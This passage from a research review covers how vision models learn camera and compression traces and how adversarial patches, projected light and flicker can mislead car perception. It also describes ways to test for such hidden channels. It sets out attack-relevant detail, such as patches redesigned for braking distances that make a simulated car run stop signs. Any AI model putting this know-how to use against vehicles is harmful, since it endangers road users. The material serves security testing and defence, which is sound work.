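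ImageNet's labelled photographs also show a link between subjects and JPEG settings. On a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect match), the link was 0.047 in the version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in a larger version. Models trained on the larger version recorded more about the settings and were more easily distracted, but this comparison is only weak evidence because the two versions also differ in other ways.

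The researchers then controlled how closely compression was tied to class. They combined 11 JPEG quality levels with two ways of storing colour to make 22 compression labels, and randomly assigned one label to each of the 1,000 classes. They recompressed a chosen share of the images in each class with that class's label and the rest with a random one. Compression gave no information about an image's class when the share was 0%, and narrowed it to about 45 classes when the share was 100%.

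As the link grew stronger, models recorded more about compression, and compression interfered more with their performance. With no link (0%), they predicted the JPEG setting only about as well as chance, and worse than a model trained on the original images. This suggests that even the weak link in ordinary ImageNet has an effect. The models also became better at predicting resizing, camera maker and aperture, although the experiment changed only the compression. Learning one shortcut therefore seems to make a model more sensitive to fine traces in general.

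Strong links between compression and content in the training pictures made the models worse at recognising the contents of ordinary test pictures. But accuracy rose when the researchers recompressed the test pictures by the same rule as the training pictures. Developers often take their test pictures from the same source as their training data, in which case a shortcut would look like an improvement and the weakness would appear only on pictures from elsewhere.

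A second experiment used the camera settings of real photographs. About 40 million of the captioned web images still had these settings in their files. The researchers sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and made three training sets of 6.4 million images each. The first was a random sample, in which the link between topics and camera settings was 0.255. They chose images for the second set to strengthen the link to 0.396, and for the third to weaken it to 0.166.

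The model trained on the set with the strongest link was the most affected by camera type and the worst at recognising contents. Training on the set with the weakest link gave the best recognition, and the resulting model was usually the least affected by camera type. Accuracy in predicting camera settings from the embeddings showed no such clear pattern, so a developer who measured only that could miss the harm. The three sets had to contain different pictures, which could explain part of the difference, but two other model designs gave consistent results.

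### Reducing the traces

One remedy is to alter images at random during training, so that the traces become less reliable. Stojnić and colleagues found that blurring reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera settings. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to greyscale reduced both.

Another remedy works on an encoder that has already been trained. The researchers added a small layer that adjusts the embeddings and trained it against a classifier that was trained to predict the JPEG setting. The layer learned to make the classifier's predictions fail while keeping the embeddings close to the originals.

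The table shows results for a model trained on ordinary ImageNet. Guessing would be correct 16.7% of the time for the JPEG setting and 11.1% for the camera maker. Distraction is in percentage points.

| Remedy | JPEG setting predicted | Camera maker predicted | Distraction from JPEG | Distraction from camera type | Contents recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
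| Altered training images | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

With both remedies, compression had almost no effect on what the model recognised, although the model's embeddings still contained some information about the compression. The added layer also reduced sensitivity to camera type, even though the researchers had trained it only on JPEG settings, so developers may not need to know every trace in advance. Recognition of image contents fell by up to 1.7 percentage points, but it stayed the same or improved slightly when the researchers added the layer to several widely used encoders.

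The benefit was larger on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as sketches, where altering the training images raised accuracy from 26.4% to 30.0%. The added layer also helped many encoders on unfamiliar pictures, especially the most sensitive encoders, but it sometimes lowered the performance of less sensitive ones.

A third approach uses several images of the same thing. This suits pathology, where laboratories stain thin slices of tissue and scan them for signs of disease. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) found that models could give different outputs for the same tissue depending on the scanner. Training data can encourage this. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) explains that in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, each tissue-source code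 stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model that recognises the source can therefore use it to identify the type of cancer.

The 2026 study trained seven existing models to give matching embeddings to the same piece of tissue under different scanners and stains. It then looked at which images the models treated as similar, and compared matches with the same disease from another hospital (*SO*) with matches from the same hospital with another disease (*OS*):

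$$\text{robustness index} = \frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

The models scored between 0.470 and 0.861 before the extra training and between 0.836 and 0.909 afterwards. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers also used the index to choose which version of each model to keep. But all seven models also improved on a separate set of 38 classification tasks. For several of them, confidence scores became a less reliable guide to whether an answer was right.

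### Detecting generated images

Sensitivity to fine traces can also be useful. CLIP embeddings separate AI-generated pictures from photographs well, and Stojnić and colleagues suspected that this ability depends partly on the same traces. They tested models from their compression experiment on pictures from 19 sources. The model trained on ordinary ImageNet was right only 57.3% of the time on average. Models trained on pictures whose compression was strongly linked to their content did noticeably better, which supports the researchers' suspicion, though none of these models was built as a detector.

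Making an encoder less sensitive could therefore make it worse at spotting generated pictures. A company that needs both abilities could use separate encoders.

Generated pictures may also contain camera traces. A model trained only on pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, learned to recognise compression and resizing even though all the pictures were saved with the same JPEG settings. The generator may have copied these traces from its training photographs.

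Tests of detectors can contain shortcuts too. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier work showing that differences in JPEG compression can make the results misleading. If the real photographs in a test are compressed and the generated images are not, a detector can score well by recognising compression.

### Useful patterns that people overlook

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a broader idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which is that small changes to an input can fool a model because it relies on patterns that people cannot see and that do predict the label but are easy to disturb.

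In their account, a *feature* is any calculation *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two possible labels, *y* = +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is *robust* if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most harmful change δ from a permitted set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

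A useful *non-robust* feature helps a model predict the correct label, but tiny changes in pixel values can make it unreliable. The outline of a dog's ears would normally survive such changes, while a faint texture common in pictures of dogs might not. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature, because both reduce errors.

The researchers tested this with pictures that looked mislabelled. For example, they might slightly change a picture of a dog so that an existing model classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". People would still see a dog. They then trained a new model only on such pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

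With randomly chosen new labels, the model was right on 63.3% of test pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every class received a fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled cats. A model that learned only from the visible contents would then get almost every test picture wrong. The new model was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned a good deal from changes that people would hardly notice.

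The researchers also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a model resistant to such attacks. Ordinary training on that set produced a much more robust model. The idea also helps explain why an image designed to fool one model often fools another, since models trained on similar data tend to learn similar features.

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that this explains every adversarial example, and they cite examples made without such features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether the features belong to the world or are artefacts, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are real. The answer matters in practice because a pattern in an animal's fur should still appear in pictures from a new camera, while a pattern left by the old camera's lens may not. The 2019 experiments did not show how many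 of the features come from cameras or file formats.

People may not be completely blind to such patterns. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two slightly altered versions of the same picture. The picture might show an omelette, with one version altered to make a neural network classify it as a cat and the other to make it classify it as a truck. The researchers asked which version looked more like a cat or, in other trials, a truck, and set no time limit for answering.

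With the smallest changes, at most two steps on a brightness scale of 256, people chose the version that the researchers had altered towards the named object 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with larger changes and was too consistent across nearly 400 participants to be chance. People chose differently from the same pair of pictures depending on the question, so they were not simply picking the clearer or more distorted one.

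An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with networks was weak and fell almost to chance under careful controls. It used different kinds of images, so both results can be right.

An influence this small is little help to a tester. Participants who saw one altered picture at a time and had to name the object made few mistakes, even when the changes were eight times as large. Someone checking images one by one would probably label them all correctly and have no reason to suspect that a model would mislabel them.

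## How a wrong image becomes a wrong driving decision

After the detector and classifier process an image, a car's software usually follows each object over several frames, compares the result with other sensors or a map, and then plans a path. Some of these steps correct errors, and others make them last longer. Most of the experiments described so far tested only the detector or classifier, so their success rates do not measure how often a car would make a wrong driving decision.

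The detector's confidence threshold removes many false objects, but it can also remove real ones whose scores have dropped, as happened with the flashing emergency lights. The classifier has less protection against errors because it must label every sign it receives, and a wrong label can pass directly to the next step.

### Why the rate per frame is not enough

Suppose a car acts on an error only if it occurs in ten consecutive frames, and each frame goes wrong 90% of the time. If the frames are independent, the chance that a particular ten all go wrong is

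$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

or 35%. The answer changes a great deal with the rule. If any ten consecutive frames within one second are enough, the chance at 30 frames per second is about 87%. If the error has to last for 60 frames, it is about 0.2%.

Frames usually aren't independent, since neighbouring ones show the same sign in the same light from nearly the same angle. A 90% error rate could mean that the system gets every frame wrong on nine approaches out of ten, in which case the chance of ten wrong frames in a row is 90%. It could also mean that every tenth frame is right, in which case ten wrong frames in a row never occur.

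Hidden input signals can cause either changing or persistent errors. Stripes that drift across a sign tend to make its label change, while GhostStripe and the infrared patterns produced the same wrong label for most of the vehicle's approach. An ordinary LED lamp can also look dark to a camera for several seconds if its flicker rate nearly matches the camera's frame rate.

### Tracking

A tracker links detections from frame to frame. It normally accepts a new object only after several detections, and keeps an existing object for a while after the detector loses it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommended setting for 30 frames per second in which a new object needs six detections and an old one is dropped only after 60 missed frames, or two seconds. Even an attack that hides an object in 98% of frames has only a 30% chance of hiding it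 throughout a given run of 60 frames, if the frames are independent.

But a tracker can also prolong an error. It estimates how each object is moving, so if the detector briefly puts a parked car in the wrong place, the tracker may estimate that the car is pulling out. At the recommended setting, this false movement can continue for up to two seconds after the detector recovers. The real car may need six new detections before the tracker starts tracking it again.

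Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 recorded driving videos. Wrong positions in three consecutive frames displaced the tracked object nearly every time, but hiding the object for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. The study used visible patches, and no car acted on the results. Research on hidden channels has mostly measured missed objects, wrong labels and confidence, so it is unclear how often flicker or stripes shift an object's position enough to displace the tracked object.

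### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from detectors would make a car drive past them. The signs carried printed patches that anyone could see. The team filmed the signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often each detector found them at each distance. A simulated car then received detections at the same rates, and its software tracked the sign, planned a path and controlled the brakes.

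None of the five combinations of patch and detector made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although one had hidden the sign 71.2% of the time on average. The patch accounted for little of that average, because that combination's detector, YOLOv2, missed the unaltered sign about 66% of the time by the same measure. It could not detect even an ordinary sign beyond about 20 metres.

The distance at which an error occurs matters more than the average. A car travelling at speed *v* with braking deceleration *a* needs a distance of

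$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph and 6 m/s², that is about 15 metres. One of the patches hid the sign well from far away, but the YOLOv3 detector still found it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracker therefore had the sign before the car needed to brake.

The researchers then redesigned the patches to work at the distances that matter for braking. The table shows the results for three detectors, with the sign-missed figures averaged over all distances.

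| Detector | Sign missed, original patch | Car crossed line | Sign missed, redesigned patch | Car crossed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The redesigned patch for YOLOv5 had a lower average than the original patch for YOLOv2, but it made the car run the stop sign in most trials.

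The zero violation rates also depended on the car's settings. In a separate test at 35 mph, the original YOLOv5 patch caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s². Gentler braking of 3.4 m/s² lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 metres, and the same patch then caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs. A patterned T-shirt from earlier research, also plainly visible, led to collisions in an average of 47% of runs even before the researchers redesigned it.

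The simulation dropped detections at random within each stretch of road, which treats the frames as independent. Real misses may come in longer runs, which a tracker handles less well. Wang, Luo and colleagues ran each setting only ten times and did not test a real car.

### Memory of signs already seen

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production cars. They did not reveal which four, but chose them from five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car could recognise only stop signs, two could recognise only speed limits, and one could recognise both.

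The researchers again used visible printed patches. They reproduced three published attacks, prepared each with two models, and drove past the altered signs three times for each combination. An attack counted as a success if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it. Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which missed the sign in all three runs.

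Part of the explanation may be that cars keep detected signs in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. They discarded it only after passing its position, whereas a tracker typically discards an object within about three seconds.

With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed on every stretch of road where the car could recognise it. An attacker who wants to create a false sign needs to succeed on only one. If *p*<sub>j</sub> is the chance of success on stretch *j*, and the stretches are independent, then

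$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_j p_j \qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_j(1-p_j)$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of working on each of five stretches, hiding the sign works 3% of the time and faking one works 97% of the time. When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied these formulas to measurements of the three published hiding attacks, the estimated success rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1%, and from 47.5% to 5.2%.

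Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks on the road. The car without a memory resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had a memory. The manufacturers' models may differ too much from those the researchers used to prepare the patches.

Memory should help a driving system with an LED sign that flickers in and out of the camera's view, because one clear sighting may be enough. It could make a briefly projected sign more dangerous for the same reason. But the shortest display in the memory test was one second, so the result may not apply to images shown for only a fraction of a second.

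The study did not test wrong labels, which are a different case. If the car keeps its first reading, an error made far from the sign could persist even if the car later reads the sign correctly. The car can correct itself as it gets closer if later readings replace earlier ones. The difference matters for the spinning infrared display, which fooled many models at 15 metres but few at 5.

### Radar, lidar and maps

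Cars often combine a camera with lidar or with radar, which uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. *Early fusion* combines the sensors' data before the software looks for objects, while *late fusion* detects objects separately in each sensor's data and then merges the results. Either can compensate for a camera error, such as missing a parked car because of lens flare.

Extra sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that redundant sensors protect against random attacks but not against an attack designed for that type of sensor. Accidental flicker poses a similar problem, since two identical cameras with the same exposure time may both miss the same flash.

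Combining sensors can also create failures. In *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) searched a simulator for crashes in which the driving program OpenPilot had a correct reading from one sensor but used a wrong reading from another. They reran each crash scenario with software that always used the most accurate sensor, and counted only the crashes this prevented. They found more than 150, none of which involved an attacker.

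In one case, a cyclist cut in front of a car running OpenPilot. The camera software missed the cyclist, who was 2.9 metres away. The radar detected the cyclist but put the distance at 3.9 metres. OpenPilot ignored the radar because its rule required the camera to be more than 50% confident before it would accept any object ahead, except at low speed near another vehicle. The car accelerated into the cyclist. With a rule like this, a drop in the camera's confidence, such as the one emergency lights can cause, could make the whole system fail. The researchers were searching for crashes, so the number they found does not show how common such failures are.

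In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (April 2026), Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. Sixteen proposed combining sensors as a defence, often without testing whether this would stop the attack. Only seven attacked systems that combine sensors, and some of those interfered with just one sensor. *Fusion is Not Enough*, for example, shows that a visible patch aimed only at the camera can make a system with both camera and lidar miss a vehicle.

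The review also includes an experiment in which the researchers added a false pedestrian to both a camera image and the matching lidar data. The model detected the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the same scene. This is limited evidence about fusion because the researchers edited stored data instead of disturbing real sensors. They also describe the model, PointPillars, elsewhere in the review as one that processes lidar data, so the false lidar points alone might have been enough to produce the detection.

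Radar and lidar cannot read signs. A car could check a map instead, but many cars may not. Wang, Xie and colleagues found 13 major brands that sold sign recognition in the United States. For 12 of them, they found no evidence that the system used anything except the camera.

### Planning, braking and the driver

An error can be harmless if the planner slows down when information is missing or inconsistent, or if the car still has enough distance to react. But the planner's decisions change what the camera records next. A car that fails to slow down reaches the next object sooner, with less time to recognise it. *AD²* (2026), a study of driving systems that use one model to turn camera images into driving commands, warns that errors can build up this way and that researchers have rarely tested for it.

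Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, examined what happens once an error reaches the planner. They ran OpenPilot in a simulator and changed the output of its vision model by amounts reported in earlier studies of visible patches. These changes could make the car ahead seem farther away than it was or the road seem to curve differently. Without any other protection, every run ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. The table shows the share of these accidents that different protections prevented.

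| Protection | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Emergency braking with the same false data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Driver alone | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver, limits on commands, and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

Automatic braking is therefore a strong safeguard against a false distance, but only if it doesn't depend on the same camera. But when both errors occurred, adding automatic braking and limits on commands lowered the share of accidents prevented from 69.2% to 51.7%, mainly because the braking system overrode the driver's steering.

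The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react. In simulations with a false curve, a driver who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 seconds. Real drivers may be less predictable than the simulated driver, which followed fixed rules.

These results apply more directly to hidden channels than the patch tests do, because the researchers changed the model's output, and the planner would receive the same false distance whatever caused it. The results do not show how often a hidden signal would produce an error as large or as long-lasting.

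### How great the risk is on the road

Tests of whole systems give good reason to think that laboratory results overstate the danger of a deliberate attack. Printed patches that fooled detectors in many frames seldom affected production cars, and often failed to make a simulated car run a stop sign. Only 15 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed included real-world tests. Many attacks with light also need darkness, low speed or careful aim. The GhostStripe tests did not include software that acted on the wrong labels, and the FLASH test used a parked car.

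The low success rates of visible patches do not apply directly to invisible signals. Trackers, memory and braking distance affect both kinds of attack, because they work on the detector's output. But a printed patch may work only at some distances, while a projector or infrared lamp can sustain the same error for most of a car's approach. On the other hand, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested their cars in sunlight of 25,000 to 30,000 lux, bright enough to overwhelm most attacks that use projected or infrared light.

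Some evidence also suggests that these signals can affect complete systems. Commercial driver-assistance systems reacted to briefly projected images, and laser bands caused collisions in a driving simulator. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that signs with alterations designed to be hard for people to notice consistently fooled a production car's sign recognition in real driving. One susceptible car model could matter a great deal if many people drive it, even if most other models resist the attack.

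The small number of test runs makes the results for individual cars uncertain. An attack that works half the time will still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. It would be very unlikely to do so in 28 combinations out of 30, so the overall finding is much stronger than any single result of zero successes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for more tests on real hardware in which the car acts on what its software detects.

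Accidental failures may be a bigger gap in the evidence. They need no attacker, and ordinary lamps, signs and emergency lights are everywhere. Even without false data, 12 of 120 OpenPilot runs by Chen and colleagues ended in an accident, ten of them when the car ahead braked suddenly on a curve. The researchers chose high-risk situations, so this is not a crash rate for normal driving, but it shows that a system can have little margin for a camera error.

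Rare failures are also easy to miss in tests. Suppose an unlucky match between a sign's flicker and a car's camera causes one dangerous misreading for every million signs passed. A test with 1,000 signs would almost certainly miss it, but a fleet of 100,000 cars that each passed 50 signs a day would have about five such misreadings a day. Nobody has measured the real rate, so the risk could be much smaller or larger.

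None of these studies traces a road crash to a hidden input channel. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to US regulators between July 2021 and May 2024, but do not give their causes. The Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles are the closest known candidates, but the experiments on lens flare did not establish what caused them. It would be hard to prove afterwards that a hidden input caused a crash. Investigators would need the camera's original frames, because a flickering lamp would look normal at the scene and a projected image would be gone.

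## Ways to find signals that testers cannot see

Investigators can rarely reconstruct a hidden signal after a crash, so the best time to find one is before a system goes into use. Ordinary testing often misses these signals, partly because testers can only try inputs they have thought of.

### Why ordinary testing misses hidden channels

A red teamer, someone who looks for failures in a system on its owner's behalf, might try a stop sign with a sticker on it or a branch half covering it. Few would think of changing the lamp above the sign, because the new lamp would look the same. Formal tests have a similar gap. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhyFuzz* that performance tests measure a sensor under the conditions it was designed for. Standard tests for electromagnetic interference go further, but they cover too few frequencies, strengths and kinds of signal to reveal many faults.

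Testers also check results by eye, deciding what a picture shows from what they can see in it. If a model gives the right answer because of something nobody can see, testers still count it as a success. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a model that separates pets from wild animals by recognising the camera, because pet owners tend to use phones and professionals use better cameras. Comparing this model with other accurate models on ordinary test photographs would reveal little, since accurate models mostly agree on them.

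Testers often look at a different picture from the one the model received, as with car dashboard screens and the full-size previews that didn't show the instructions in the shrunken images.

### Saving images between processing steps

The 2024 review by Kühr and colleagues suggests that researchers have the same difficulty. It covers 77 papers, 42 on security and 35 on robustness, meaning how well a system copes with ordinary disturbances such as bad weather. Robustness researchers had paid much more attention than security researchers to the data preparation layer, which includes the ISP. Few people had asked whether an attacker could exploit ISP changes that improve pictures or detection. The review rated all four attacks on this layer as medium risk, but four attacks are too few to show that the layer is fairly safe. It found no attack or defence that considered the sensor's colour filters,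 although car cameras often use unusual ones.

Equipment may be part of the reason. Many of the studies used stored pictures, simulations, smartphones or semi-professional cameras. One of those cameras had a sensor ten times as large in area as the phone sensor in another study, and sensor size affects image quality. These results may not apply to a car camera.

Kühr and colleagues built an open testbed from a Raspberry Pi computer and a wide-angle camera module with an HDR mode, which together cost about $70. For each exposure, it saves the sensor's output before the image signal processor (ISP) and the finished picture after it. Any difference between the two therefore comes from the processing, not a change in the scene. The testbed's other programs compare two images pixel by pixel, over the whole picture or a chosen area, and run an object detector on them. If the detector finds a pedestrian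 in one version but not the other, the tester knows which step to investigate.

In a demonstration, the researchers placed a stop sign ten metres from the camera and aimed a laser rangefinder into the lens from just below the sign. The table shows the detector's confidence.

| Object reported | No laser | Laser, HDR off | Laser, HDR on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.9996 | Not detected | 0.9895 |
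| Train (really a building) | Not reported | 0.9923 | 0.9672 |

HDR brought back the stop sign but did not remove the false train. A tester who checked only the sign would have considered HDR a complete success. The test covered a single scene, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the testbed than as a measure of HDR's protection.

The sensor chip has already processed the testbed's earliest image, so if the chip merges several exposures, the tester sees only the merged result. Saved images reveal a signal only if it was present during the test, so the tester still needs some idea of which signals to try.

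### Listing what a sensor responds to

One way to get such ideas is to work through the sensor's design. Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, describe a sensor as a chain of components. Each has a *transfer function*, a formula that gives its output for any input:

$$x_{i+1}=f_i(x_i,\,n_i)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the signal that component *i* is meant to receive, and *n*<sub>i</sub> is the noise that enters with it. Each component's output is the next component's input. Components normally don't check whether their input is genuine, so an unwanted signal that enters early can reach the final reading.

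The engineer first lists the places where a signal could enter. These include the part that converts light, sound or movement into electricity, and later points such as a wire that acts as an antenna. The engineer then compares the range of signals each part responds to with the range the sensor is supposed to measure.

The table gives some examples from Yan, Shin and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and the review by Kühr and colleagues.

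| Sensor | Intended input | Other inputs that can change its output |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Visible light | Near-infrared light, sound that moves the lens, electromagnetic interference |
| Microphone | Sound from 20 Hz to 20 kHz | Ultrasound, radio waves, laser light |
| Accelerometer | Movement | Sound |
| Touchscreen | Touch | Electric fields |

A signal outside the intended range does not always matter, because a later filter may remove it. The engineer therefore also looks for effects that could turn it into a believable reading. Yan, Shin and colleagues list five:

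- a component reaches its maximum output
- nonlinear distortion creates new frequencies
- parts such as diodes and capacitors extract a slow signal from a fast one
- sampling causes aliasing
- a filter weakens an unwanted frequency without removing it

Blocking any step in an attack's chain stops the attack. Yan, Shin and colleagues suggest defending against every known step, even if nobody has found a complete attack that uses it. A new attack would then have to use only unknown steps.

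To show that the method can predict attacks, they took a 2013 attack on microphones and a 2015 attack on gyroscopes. They argue that an engineer could have combined their steps to foresee two attacks published in 2017, including DolphinAttack. This is encouraging, but they already knew which attacks the method had to predict.

The list is limited by the engineer's knowledge of the parts, and data sheets can have gaps, such as how microphones respond above 20 kHz. Yan, Shin and colleagues therefore advise designers to check that real components follow their formulas even with abnormal inputs. Their method does not yet cover signals that change a component's behaviour, for instance by heating it. It also deliberately leaves out digital processing, such as resizing, and changes to the thing being measured. For example, the list would not include a pattern projected onto a stop sign, because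 the camera records it correctly.

### Sweeping through light and camera settings

The engineer can test the items on the list with a *sweep*, which varies one quantity in steps and records what happens. For a camera, the equipment could be a lamp with adjustable flicker and wavelength, a few road signs and a way to fix the exposure time. The engineer first films the signs under steady visible light, then films them again at each lamp setting and runs the model on all the videos. This produces a list of settings at which the picture, the label or the detector confidence changes. Camera makers' flicker measures can describe the picture, but they do not show whether the model's answer changed.

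The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Trying 100 flicker rates with ten values each for duty cycle, exposure time, wavelength, surrounding light and distance makes ten million combinations. At three seconds each, testing them all would take almost a year without a break, for one camera and one sign. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the space of possible attack signals as infinite.

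Coarse steps save time but can miss narrow effects. A sweep in 10 Hz steps would skip from 180 to 190 Hz and miss the 180.5 Hz lamp that seemed to pulse like a turn signal. Covering 90 to 1,000 Hz in half-hertz steps takes 1,821 tests.

The aliasing formula can reduce that number. Slow pulses appear at frequencies close to multiples of the frame rate, and at 30 frames per second there are 31 multiples in this range. Testing each multiple and the frequency half a hertz above it takes 62 tests. But this shortcut covers only the effect that the formula describes, and could miss problems caused by the timing of rows or HDR exposures.

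Simulation is faster than a bench test and can cover many more combinations. But it includes only the effects its programmers knew about, and the flicker simulation by Wittpahl and colleagues left out HDR. A sensible approach is to use simulation to choose the most suspicious settings, then test those on the real camera, along with some random settings in case the simulation is wrong.

### Automated search

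*Fuzzing* means testing software with large numbers of unexpected inputs. PhyFuzz applies the idea to sensors. It generates a sound, laser or electromagnetic signal and directs it at the sensor. It then compares statistics of the sensor's output, such as the average and variation, with their normal range. Because different faults tend to change the output in different ways, the program keeps any signal that produces a new kind of output and tries variations of it. It repeats suspicious tests to rule out chance disturbances, then sorts the faults into known types where it can.

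Zheng and colleagues tested 13 sensors of nine types, including microphones, accelerometers, pressure sensors and cameras. They found 46 vulnerabilities, six of them previously undisclosed. For four sensors, they also compared PhyFuzz with ordinary frequency sweeps that took a similar amount of time. The table shows how many tests each method needed to find every type of fault it detected.

| Sensor | Frequency sweep | PhyFuzz |
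|---|---|---|
| Microphone | 2,802 | 37 |
| Accelerometer | 2,098 | 100 |
| Gyroscope | 800 | 300 |
| Pressure sensor | 1,700 | 172 |

The sweeps mainly varied the frequency, while PhyFuzz could also change the signal's strength and shape. An expert who already suspected a particular fault could have designed a better sweep, but PhyFuzz is also meant for the many companies that buy sensors and have no such expert.

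PhyFuzz found electromagnetic faults in one of the two cameras and none in the other. The researchers did not test either camera with lasers, and they did not use flickering lamps or infrared patterns at all. The clean result for the second camera therefore does not rule out faults from most of the signals that have fooled sign-reading software. PhyFuzz also reduces each picture to a few statistics, which might hardly change if stripes covered only a small, distant sign. Its test signals resemble those in earlier attacks, so it could miss a fault that only a very different signal would trigger.

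Other researchers have tried to guide the search by how the whole machine behaves. *ConTest* (2025) uses a *Lyapunov function*, a number that falls as a stable machine settles towards its target. An input that makes the number rise may be pushing the machine out of control, so the program can use the number to choose which input to try next. This could help a tester focus on signals that affect a vehicle's movement. It would be less useful for finding signals that give a car the wrong speed limit, since the car can follow that limit smoothly.

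### Mapping a model's errors by spatial frequency

The next question is how the model reacts to patterns in the image. Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark stripes, each with its own width and direction. Broad stripes have a low spatial frequency and fine ones a high spatial frequency. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured which of these waves cause a model to make mistakes. They added one wave at a time to a set of labelled test images:

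$$\widetilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here *X* is the original image, *U*<sub>i,j</sub> is the wave and *v* is its strength, which stays the same throughout the test. The value of *r* is randomly +1 or −1, which swaps the light and dark stripes in some images. The researchers then recorded the share of images the model got wrong and repeated the test for the next wave.

The result is a square chart called a *Fourier heat map*. Each point stands for one wave, and its colour shows the error rate for that wave. The broadest waves are at the centre and the finest are at the edges. A point's direction from the centre matches the direction in which the wave's brightness changes, so horizontal bands appear directly above and below the centre. Opposite points represent the same wave, so the map is symmetrical. The 100 Hz lamp in the earlier example left just over two cycles of bands down the picture,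 so they would appear about two steps from the centre.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a model with ordinary training made many errors everywhere except near the centre of the map. Adding random noise to the training images made the model much less sensitive to fine patterns but more sensitive to the broadest ones. The same trade-off appeared with realistic disturbances. Training with noise raised accuracy on grainy pictures from 68% to 92%, but lowered it from 90% to 72% on foggy pictures and from 82% to 57% on pictures with altered contrast. A developer who adds noise to make a model more robust could therefore make it worse on the broad bands from a rolling shutter, though Yin and colleagues did not test such bands.

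They also found direct evidence that models can use detail people hardly see. They trained and tested models on ImageNet photographs after removing everything except the finest patterns. The filtered pictures looked almost blank, so the researchers amplified them to show readers what remained. The models' accuracy was still above 50%, compared with 76% for a model trained and tested on unfiltered pictures.

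A map can require a lot of computing. The ImageNet map has 63 by 63 points, or 1,985 different waves, not counting duplicates. Testing each wave on all 50,000 validation images takes about 100 million classifications, although a smaller sample of images can give a rough map.

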